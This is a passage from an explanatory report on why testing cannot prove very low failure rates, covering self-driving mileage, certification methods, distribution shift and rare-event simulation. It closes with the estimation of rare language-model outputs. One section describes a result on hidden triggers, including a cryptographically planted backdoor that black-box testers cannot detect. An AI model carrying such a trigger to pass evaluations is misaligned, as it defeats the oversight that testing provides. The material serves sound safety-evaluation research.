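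Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument after two decades and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulator was realistic and the program that marked the answers was correct. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the other evidence about it and the money available for testing.

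The argument is about what engineers can show before a system enters service. Some systems have proved extremely reliable in use, but nobody could have known that from the tests.

### How many miles

Self-driving cars have an easier standard to meet, because human drivers fail much more often than aircraft systems do. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. This figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

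| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that is close to the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

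The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent improvement in safety, assuming the cars really are that much safer. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and more than 500 years to drive the 11 billion. By 2015 Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles.

Today's fleets are far larger. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, including about 31 million in the previous three months. At that pace the total would have reached roughly 250 million by September 2026, and fleet growth has probably taken it higher. That is enough for the injury and crash comparisons in the table and close to the lowest figure for deaths, but less than a fortieth of the 11 billion.

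The 275 million miles also have to be free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human fatality rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a like-for-like comparison arguably has to include this one. A test that allows for one death needs about 435 million miles. Waymo has also changed its software many times over those miles, so its record combines results from different versions of the system.

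### Adding prior confidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation considers only a car's mileage. Developers do a great deal of engineering and simulation before a car reaches the road, and an assessor might reasonably give them some credit for it. Bayesian statistics can take this earlier work into account, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few assessors could justify one.

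Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below this level". It then uses the distribution that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit the statement. Earlier versions covered only tests without failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to tests with some failures, which is more realistic for learned systems.

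With no failures, the least favourable distribution is easy to find. Say the assessor wants to show that a car's death rate is below the human rate h, and starts with confidence c that it is below a tenth of that. The worst case puts all of c at exactly h/10, the highest rate the statement allows, and all the remaining belief just above h, where the car is too dangerous but as likely as possible to get through the test. After n clean miles, the confidence that the car beats human drivers is

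c × e^(−hn/10) / [c × e^(−hn/10) + (1 − c) × e^(−hn)]

Here e^(−hn) is the probability of driving n miles without a death when the death rate is h. For a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the formula gives the following requirements.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is below a tenth of the human rate | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is below the human rate |
|---|---|
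| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |
| 95% | None |

To reach 95 per cent confidence, an assessor who starts at 50 per cent needs slightly more miles than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, while one who starts at 95 per cent needs no test. A feasible amount of driving has much less effect than the starting point. If the assessor starts at 90 per cent, a million failure-free miles raises the confidence to 90.1 per cent.

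*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is optimistic that high initial confidence could reduce the necessary testing to a feasible amount. The arithmetic supports this, but someone must still justify that confidence, which is harder for a neural network than for conventional software. In a December 2025 message on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers behind the 2020 study conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on people's initial confidence.

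The method helps little in aviation. An assessor who starts out 90 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10 billion hours would still need 830 million failure-free hours to be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

### Levy and Perl's certificate

In April 2026, Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem proposed a two-stage method meant to give regulators a numerical bound without such long tests. First, an authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations the model must tolerate, such as a certain amount of glare or sensor noise. The developer or an outside assessor then uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to estimate how often the model fails within that range. Both tools need only the model's answers and their confidence scores. The model passes if the upper bound on its failure rate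 is no higher than the authority's limit.

RoMA examines one input at a time. The input might be a photograph of a pedestrian that the network classifies correctly, with "lamp post" as the highest-scoring wrong answer. RoMA creates many randomly altered copies within the permitted range, runs them through the network and records the highest score any wrong answer receives on each copy. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, it transforms the scores and tests again. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would pass a chosen threshold.

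Suppose 1,000 altered copies give "lamp post" an average score of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and a score above 0.52 counts as a failure. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and a normally distributed score would exceed it about once in a billion times. But the highest score among the 1,000 copies would typically be about 0.33, so the one-in-a-billion figure relies on the assumption that scores still follow a normal curve far above any that were observed.

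gRoMA repeats this for a random set of photographs from one category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results. It then adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far an average is likely to be from the true value.

### Two checks and a long extrapolation

Levy and Perl cite two comparisons of RoMA's estimates with exact answers. On networks of 300 neurons from ACAS Xu, an experimental system for avoiding collisions between aircraft, RoMA came within 1 per cent of the probabilities from an exact counting method. It took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. In a language test with random typing errors, RoMA estimated that a model's answers would hold up 94.44 per cent of the time, and the true figure was 94.61 per cent. This was encouraging because scores in such tests often fail the check for normality.

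But these checks do not validate an estimate of one in a billion. In the language test the model failed about 5 per cent of the time, so 1,000 samples would contain around 54 failures. Counting the failures in 20,000 samples would have been about as accurate as using the curve. The estimate was off by 0.17 percentage points, which is 1.7 million times a failure rate of one in a billion.

A curve fitted to test scores can match most of them well and still be badly wrong at the extremes. If one altered photograph in 10,000 had glare in exactly the place that makes the network see a lamp post, a sample of 1,000 copies would miss the problem 90 per cent of the time. The other scores could look normal, and RoMA would then report a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate was 100,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which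 can lead to an unsafe system being certified.

Their margin of error creates a separate problem. For 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(100) / (2 × margin²)

samples. With a margin of one in a billion, this comes to about 2.3 × 10^18, or 73 million years of work at a thousand images a second. Levy and Perl point out that developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't give this number. The exact bound from (1 − p)^n needs only 4.6 × 10^9 samples without a failure, which would take 53 days at the same speed. Hoeffding's inequality is so much more expensive because it has to hold for any average of bounded values, including ones that vary far more than a string of almost unbroken successes.

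The proposed certificate for automatic braking has further gaps. Levy and Perl set the limit at one failure in a billion operating hours, but RoMA's probabilities are per altered image, and converting them to an hourly rate requires knowing how errors in successive images are related. gRoMA also tests only photographs that the network already classifies correctly. A network that misses every wheelchair user could still get an excellent score, because those pictures would be left out of the calculation. Levy and Perl describe the braking example as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it.

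If the scores do not fit a normal curve, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of variations until they do, or counting every case exactly. Exact counting is impractical for large networks. If the range is narrowed to make the scores fit, the certificate could fail to cover the conditions that drivers meet.

The first stage could be useful without the second. It would require an authority to state an acceptable failure rate in public, and assessors could then test against it by counting failures. To be 99 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need 46,000 independent inputs without a failure, the same number as for the Sizewell software. They would not have to assume a bell curve or have access to the network's parameters. Running the images at a thousand a second would take less than a minute, so most of the work would be collecting 46,000 separate encounters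 that represent the road, without leaving out those the network gets wrong.

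## Why test results may not carry over to new and stressful conditions

A failure rate from testing is an average over the test conditions, weighted by how often each one came up. If the mix of conditions changes, the failure rate can change even if the model doesn't.

Suppose testers put a braking system through 100,000 encounters with pedestrians. Only 0.1 per cent of these, or 100, take place at night on streets where a power cut has put out the lights. The car misses one pedestrian in 50 on these dark streets and one in 100,000 everywhere else. Its average failure rate is

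0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.02 ≈ 0.00003

or about 3 in 100,000. Then a storm cuts the power to much of the city, and for one night half of all encounters take place on dark streets. The rate becomes

0.5 × 0.00001 + 0.5 × 0.02 ≈ 0.01

or 1 in 100, which is more than 300 times higher.

A failure-free record has the same weakness. By the rule of three, 300,000 encounters without a miss give 95 per cent confidence that the average miss rate is below 1 in 100,000. But only 300 of those encounters happened on dark streets, which is enough to bound the miss rate there at only 1 in 100. For the night of the power cut, the testers could claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 200, a bound 500 times weaker than the original.

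Statisticians call this recalculation importance weighting. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes weighting each labelled test result by the current frequency of its conditions divided by their frequency in the tests. In the example, each dark encounter counts as 500 encounters and each of the rest as about half of one. The new estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the 100 dark encounters, and their two misses are compatible with any true miss rate from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. If a condition never came up in testing, there are no results to reweight, which is the problem with testing a missile-warning model for a nuclear crisis.

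Importance weighting also assumes that a given set of conditions leads to the same outcomes as in the tests, which is often doubtful in an emergency.

### What an emergency changes

People behave differently in a power cut. The traffic signals fail along with the street lights, so pedestrians cross wherever they can, and some walk in the road to avoid fallen branches. If all 100 test encounters in the dark involved somebody using a crossing, the miss rate in a power cut could be far higher than one in 50.

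Emergencies also bring several unusual conditions at once. Suppose heavy rain, a dirty camera lens, dead street lights and people walking in the road each occur in 1 per cent of test encounters. A storm causes all four, so during one they might coincide in a large share of encounters, rather than the one in 100 million expected if they were independent. Testing each condition separately doesn't show what happens when they combine. For example, spray can degrade the camera and the lidar at the same time, so the lidar no longer makes up for the camera.

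A model can fail when familiar things appear in an unfamiliar combination. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, an essay that draws on about 30 years of work on self-driving cars, Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may not include enough of the combinations that change what the car should do. Twenty conditions, each present or absent, make more than a million combinations.

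Finally, every car in a fleet runs the same network and meets the emergency at the same time. Suppose 1,000 cars each encounter one pedestrian a minute. At the ordinary rate of 3 misses in 100,000 encounters, the fleet misses a pedestrian about once every half hour. At 1 in 100, it misses ten a minute. A yearly average spreads those failures over 12 months, but the emergency services must handle them in one evening. Calls for help from cars that can't interpret a situation cluster in the same way, and Koopman urges robotaxi companies to plan for enough remote staff to handle a surge of calls during a power outage.

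### A trigger too rare to show up in testing

The testers in the power-cut example at least saw two failures in the dark. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) examines how wrong an estimate can be when testers have probably seen no such failures.

Srivastava considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one unless the input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger has probability e in testing and a larger probability d in use. One of the paper's examples is a car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. The loss is the harm done by an output, on a scale from 0 to 1, and L is the difference between the average loss with the trigger and without it. A tester draws m random samples from the test conditions and estimates the average loss in use. Whatever method the tester uses, the expected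 error in the worst case is at least

(dL / 4) × (1 − e)^m

Suppose one test input in 100,000 contains the trigger (e = 0.00001), half of the inputs in use contain it (d = 0.5), and the trigger turns perfect behaviour into certain failure (L = 1). With 10,000 samples, the formula gives 0.125 × 0.905, about 0.11. The estimated failure rate would be off by at least 11 percentage points on average.

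The proof compares a safe model with one that fails whenever it meets the trigger. The two agree on every other input. In use, the safe model never fails and the other fails half the time. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of the 10,000 samples contains the trigger. If none does, the tester gets identical results from both models and has to give the same estimate of the failure rate for both. An estimate of zero would be right for the safe model and off by 0.5 for the other, while an estimate of 0.25 would be off by 0.25 for both. Whatever the estimate, the average error across the two models is at least 0.25.

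Multiplying 0.25 by 0.905 gives 0.23, so the true limit is about twice as bad for the tester as the one the published formula gives. Srivastava's proof loses the factor of two because it counts only the errors of estimates that fall on the wrong side of the midpoint.

| Random test samples | Chance that none contains the trigger | Lower bound on the worst-case error (published formula) |
|---|---|---|
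| 10,000 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.046 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.000006 |

The rule of three applies to triggers as it does to failures, so a tester needs about 300,000 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

### Testers who choose their own inputs

Testers don't have to sample at random. If they suspect that snow is a problem, they can go and drive in snow, and the formula above no longer applies to them. Srivastava has a separate result for adaptive testers, who choose each input in the light of the model's earlier answers. In this version, a random function scatters the trigger over all possible inputs, so that no input looks more suspicious than any other. Every choice has the same probability e of hitting the trigger, and m choices have a probability of at most m × e. The worst-case error is then at least

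(eL / 4) × (1 − me)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.000002, or some 50,000 times smaller than 0.11. The probability d no longer appears because a trigger scattered at random is, on average, as rare in use as it is in testing. The tester can't search for it effectively, but users will seldom meet it either. Srivastava needs cryptography to make a trigger that is common in use and still hidden from an adaptive tester. Someone with a secret key can produce inputs that contain the trigger, but a tester without the key has no practical way to do so. This fits a deliberately planted backdoor much better than a natural condition such as snow.

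The paper is a single-author preprint, and its derivation of the result on probes, which read a model's internals, still contains an abandoned calculation. The bound for random sampling is short enough to check by hand, and it holds. But it concerns the worst case, and Srivastava acknowledges that it doesn't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. The two models in the proof behave identically until the trigger appears, whereas a real detector that fails in snow would probably do a little worse in sleet too, which would give testers some warning. Experiments are needed to find out whether such warnings are reliable.

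### Predicting accuracy in new conditions

For some years, experiments comparing many models were encouraging because models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data usually also had higher accuracy on data from a new source. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging across examples can produce this pattern. They trained up to 4,200 models per task, recorded which examples from the new source each model got right, and searched for groups of examples on which the models with the best ordinary test scores did worst.

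For chest X-rays, the new source was a collection that none of the models had trained on. Across all 71,433 images, the correlation between the models' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on the new source was 0.86. Across 55,000 of those images, it was −0.60, meaning that models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse. For wildlife photographs from a new camera location, the correlation was 0.89 overall and −0.77 in a group of about 1,000. That group included partly hidden animals and infrared shots. The excluded photographs looked more like the training data, such as a daylight shot of a bobcat in the middle of the frame.

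A search like this might find such groups by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues selected the groups using some of the models and checked them on others. Random groups of the same size kept the positive correlation. The effect also varies a lot, and in one set of sketches the largest such group made up only 6 per cent of the images. The search needs the right answers for the new data, so it can't be used to give advance warning. Still, a manufacturer that picks the detector with the best average score could end up with one of the worse ones for a large share of the pedestrians it will have to detect.

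Other researchers try to predict accuracy from unlabelled pictures of the new conditions. One method uses the model's confidence in its answers. If a model is right on 90 per cent of the ordinary test pictures, the method finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90 per cent of them. If the model exceeds that level on only 60 per cent of the new pictures, the predicted accuracy is 60 per cent. This works only if the model becomes less confident when it is wrong.

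*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 models. It counted a method as effective on a data set if the method's ranking of the models closely matched their ranking by true accuracy (a rank correlation above 0.7).

- On two collections of small pictures with artificial damage, nine of the ten methods were effective. On two harder collections with similar damage, only four and two were.
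- When the main change was the background behind the object, nine were effective.
- On two collections of wildlife photographs from new camera locations, none was.
- On three collections that tested a group for which the training data were misleading, at most one was. In one of these, the training portraits showed mostly blond women and dark-haired men, and the models confidently labelled blond men as not blond.

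The portraits are the most worrying case for safety, because these methods can't detect a mistake that a model makes confidently. Yu and colleagues also found that one of the better methods became less reliable as they increased the artificial damage, although some methods worked well under other large changes. Even with a perfect ranking, an assessor would know only which detector is best in snow, not whether it misses one pedestrian in 100 or one in 100,000.

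Newer work tries to rely less on the model's own confidence. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a large outside model as a second opinion and reports consistent improvements over earlier methods. This should help when the two models make different mistakes, but less if they learned from similar pictures. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) points out that every method needs assumptions about how the new conditions differ from the old ones.

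A few labelled examples from the rare condition can also be misleading, especially if developers use them to choose between models. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that models' scores on the data used to select them significantly overestimated their later performance. It warns that if those data include only two examples from a minority group, an extensive search may select a model that got both right by luck. If each candidate had a 50% chance of getting each example right, about one in four would get both right.

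### The chance of meeting something new

Testers can estimate how often a system will meet a kind of situation that never came up in testing. They can use the Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. The probability that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations.

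Suppose testers log 10,000 encounters, sort them into kinds and find that 50 kinds occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5 per cent. The estimate treats an encounter picked at random from the log as if it came after all the others. It would have been new at that point only if it was the sole example of its kind, which is true of 50 of the 10,000 encounters.

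The estimate is close to correct on average, since its bias shrinks in proportion to the number of observations (*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, 2017). Any single estimate can be further off. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives a limit on the error that shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so making the limit ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many observations.

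The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a kind of encounter. If the log records only the weather and the time of day, the estimate will be zero because every kind will have turned up many times, but if it also records clothing, posture and the angle of the light, the estimate will be 100 per cent because every encounter will be unique. The log should record only the details that affect the network's behaviour, and with a black-box model nobody knows which details those are.

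Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) ran into this in *Blind-Spot Mass* when they extended the idea to kinds with too few examples. In one data set from wearable motion sensors, sorting by activity alone gave 14 kinds, and adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement gave 78. With an even finer division, about 95 per cent of what the device would encounter in use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. The figure is this high because the data sets are small and divided so finely.

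Good-Turing also assumes independent observations from one unchanging set of conditions, so an estimate from ordinary driving doesn't hold during a storm. Most new situations are harmless, so for safety it makes more sense to count only the kinds that matter, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) does in a different setting. If the log contains six kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next encounter brings a new kind of failure is about 6 in 10,000. That risk remains even if engineers repair every failure they have seen.

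### When rare events dominate the risk

Koopman has argued since at least 2018 that this remaining risk could be the main obstacle to safe self-driving cars. Most developers test their cars by driving until something fails, fixing it and driving again. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that this method may never make the cars acceptably safe if the surprises on the road have a heavy tail, meaning that a huge number of different events are each very rare but together quite common.

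In two hypothetical worlds, a car meets one dangerous surprise per million miles. The first world has ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 10 million miles. The second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Developers drive 100 million miles in each world, meet about 100 surprises and fix every kind they meet.

Suppose developers see 100 surprises over 100 million miles and fix every kind they see. If there are ten kinds, they will have seen each one about ten times, and almost no risk will be left. If there are 100,000 kinds, nearly all of the 100 surprises will have been different, and the fixes will have reduced the risk by about 0.1 per cent.

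Severe events can make this problem worse. Koopman compares it to estimating a lottery's payout from a million tickets. The sample will probably not include a jackpot, although jackpots account for much of the money paid out.

It is unclear which of the two worlds is closer to real roads. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, report that extreme behaviour by both human and automated drivers follows a heavy-tailed curve. This fits Koopman's picture, but the curve describes how far drivers depart from normal behaviour, not how many kinds of hazard exist. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) claims only that the probability of substantial risk from such hazards after deployment cannot be ignored.

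The example with 100,000 kinds is also too pessimistic because it assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of event. Training a network on wheelchair users may help it with people on mobility scooters, and teaching a car to slow down for any large patch of standing water could deal with many sorts of flooded road. Koopman agrees that generalising from observed events to whole classes of them will help. But the example also assumes that every repair works, and he notes that retraining sometimes fails to fix the problem.

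Developers could use their own records to find out which case applies to them. If there are ten kinds of surprise, hardly any surprise in the log would be the only one of its kind. In the other case, nearly all of them would be, and the Good-Turing estimate would be one new kind of surprise per million miles, the same as the rate before any repairs.

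## Estimating failure rates too small to observe directly

Developers who have fixed every failure in their log still need to know how often the car will fail in the future. Simulation helps, because a computer can generate encounters with pedestrians much faster than a fleet can accumulate them on the road. But plain Monte Carlo sampling, which means running random encounters and counting the failures, is slow even on a computer.

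If the failure rate is p, then n runs produce about np failures, give or take the square root of np. Estimating p to within about 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 failures, which means 100 million runs if p is one in a million. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that estimating a rate of 10^−r takes about 10^(r+2) runs. At one second per run, estimating a rate of one in a billion would take a simulator about 3,200 years. By the rule of three, 3 million runs without a failure would show that the rate is below one in a million, but not whether it is one in 10 million or one in 10 trillion.

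Rare-event estimation reduces the number of simulation runs needed by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting the estimate for that change. The two main techniques are importance sampling and multilevel splitting.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw inputs from a distribution that contains more failures than normal use does, and give each failure a weight that corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in normal use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate in use is

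P = average of f(x) × p(x) / q(x), over inputs drawn from q

If an input is 100 times as common in the test as in use, a failure on it counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average for any test distribution q that can produce every failure, but it is far more precise with a good q than with a poor one.

Suppose a braking system fails only when a low sun dazzles its camera. This happens in one encounter in 10,000, and the car then misses one pedestrian in 100, so the failure rate is one in a million. Testers put the low sun into half of 20,000 simulated runs and see about 100 failures. Each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

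100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001

The error is about 10 per cent. Plain sampling would need 5,000 times as many runs for the same precision.

These testers knew to look for glare. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that finds the inputs to test without knowing in advance what causes failures, provided that the inputs follow a normal distribution and the testers have the network's parameters. The algorithm searches for the most probable input that makes the network fail and centres the test distribution there. Because failures can lie in several separate regions, it then rules out the part of the input space that this point covers and searches the rest, repeating this until it has a centre for every region. Bai and colleagues prove that sampling around all these centres is efficient. However, pictures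 of real streets don't follow a normal distribution, and an outside assessor rarely has the parameters.

### What happens if testers miss a failure region

Without a search of that kind, testers can easily overlook a whole type of failure. Suppose the braking system also misses people pushing heavily loaded bicycles, with no glare involved, in nine encounters out of a million, which brings the true failure rate to ten in a million. The testers, who know only about glare, run the same 20,000 simulations.

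The testers have a 91 per cent chance of seeing no bicycle failure in the 10,000 runs without glare. If they see none, they will report a failure rate of about one in a million with an estimated error of 10 per cent, although the true rate is ten times higher. They calculate that error only from the failures they saw, so it doesn't reflect the ones they missed.

If the test does produce one bicycle failure, that failure has a weight of about 2, because encounters without glare are half as common in the test as in use. It raises the estimate to about 100 in a million, which is ten times too high. Over many repetitions, the estimates would average out to the right answer. But testers usually run the experiment once, and the most likely result is an estimate that looks precise but is far too low.

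### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't require testers to know which conditions cause failures. It requires a score for how close each run came to one, such as the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian. The method then works in stages:

1. Simulate 1,000 random encounters and record the smallest gap in each.
2. Find the distance that only the closest 100 runs got below, say three metres.
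3. Discard the other 900 runs and copy the 100 survivors until there are 1,000 runs again.
4. Make small random changes to each copy, for example to the pedestrian's speed or the angle of the sun. Reject any change that takes the gap back above three metres, and accept the others at rates that keep the runs representative of encounters this close.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new runs, using a smaller distance each time, until the car hits the pedestrian.

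The failure rate is the product of the fractions that survive:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(failure, given the last level)

If each of six stages has a survival rate of one in ten, the overall failure rate is one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative variance of each estimated fraction is (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the stages are independent, the six variances add up to about 0.054, so the 6,000 runs give an estimate with a relative error of √0.054, or about 23 per cent. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same relative error.

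The real error is larger because copies resemble the runs they came from, so a thousand copies contain less information than a thousand independent runs. A poor score can cause an even larger error. If the car brakes normally for most people with loaded bicycles and fails completely for a few, the normal runs show a comfortable gap and step 3 discards them. Splitting finds failures that near misses lead up to, so it would help little with the hidden triggers Srivastava describes.

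### Cars and aircraft in simulators

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 to examine a prototype system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. The method searches for the most probable way a system could fail. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as pilots' manoeuvres and sensor noise. It earns a reward for causing a near collision, reduced if the disturbances it used were improbable. The system under test can remain a black box. The method helps engineers predict failures by giving them plausible accidents to study, but it doesn't estimate the failure rate.

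O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues estimated a failure rate in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). They ran an entire driving system, including its neural networks, in simulated motorway traffic. Importance sampling made the evaluation 2 to 20 times faster than plain sampling.

Some of the same researchers published neural bridge sampling in 2020. Like splitting, it approaches failure in stages, but each stage draws from a distribution that favours dangerous runs slightly more than the last, instead of applying a hard cut-off. The method compares samples from neighbouring stages to estimate the ratio of their distributions' normalising constants, and multiplies these ratios to get the failure rate. This works well only if neighbouring stages overlap, so a neural network reshapes the samples from one stage to look more like those from the next.

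Feng and colleagues reported much larger gains in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then weighted each crash by how likely it was in ordinary traffic. The training used only the critical moments, because uneventful driving would have added little to it. In trials that combined a real car on a test track with virtual traffic, they reported that the method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A factor of 100,000 would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to 2,750, if it also applied to deaths and the virtual drivers behaved like real ones.

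### Errors in the simulator

All these methods estimate the failure rate in the simulator, so more runs bring the estimate closer to that rate but not to the rate on the road. If low sun is ten times as common in a real city as in the simulated one, the estimated rate of failures from glare will be ten times too low, however many runs testers use.

Small modelling errors matter more for rare events than for common ones. Suppose a system fails when its sensor noise exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million times under a normal distribution. If the real noise has a standard deviation 10 per cent larger than the simulated noise, the same threshold is 4.32 standard deviations away, and the failure rate is about eight in a million. Engineers could easily overlook a 10 per cent difference in everyday data. In splitting, errors multiply from stage to stage, so if the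 simulator underestimates the probability of each of six steps towards a crash by 20 per cent, the estimate is about a quarter of the true rate.

Some testers replace a slow simulator with a neural network that has learned to predict which runs end in failure. Bai and colleagues give this as one use for their method. The estimated failure rate then also reflects the network's mistakes. No statistical technique can recover a failure that the simulator can't produce, such as a reaction to wet road markings when the simulator draws all roads dry.

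### Rare outputs of language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can run the model itself, without simulating a physical world, and can sometimes check an estimate against a brute-force count.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating such rates on three small models of one, two and four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would get the highest score on random strings from one of eight simple distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. The tokens were harmless but useful for the test because they were rare, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities with about 4.3 billion random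 inputs per case, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

One group of methods, importance sampling, calculated which changes to the input would raise the target token's score and sampled such inputs more often. The other group, activation extrapolation, estimated the token's probability without searching for inputs that produced it. Its main method recorded the model's internal values just before the final output, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined parts from different inputs. This turned 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the token. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

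Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was more accurate. But importance sampling gives an estimate of zero unless it finds at least one input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it might work when nobody can find a failing input. An output with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in the 4.3 billion inputs used to calculate their reference values, so at that probability the reference value has an error of nearly 50 per cent.

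### How to score an estimate

An estimate of one in 10 million for a true rate of one in a million is wrong by the same factor as an estimate of one in 100,000, but it is the more dangerous mistake. Wu and Hilton used a penalty that reflects this. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too high gets a penalty of 1.4, and one ten times too low gets 6.7. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. Their own penalty stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning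 that a forecaster does best on average by reporting an honest estimate.

Parulekar and Liu also applied multilevel splitting to a model's internal values and compared it with the earlier methods on the same test cases. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate.

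A safety assessor might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, though this tendency was seen in very small models and may not hold for a large one. Splitting sometimes produced severe underestimates, which Parulekar and Liu attribute to a poor match between the model's internal values and the distribution they had assumed for those values.

### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

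A company may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to users who send millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the failures that appear only at the larger scale. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues measure the probability of a harmful answer for each test query, even if no harmful answer has appeared, and then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of queries.

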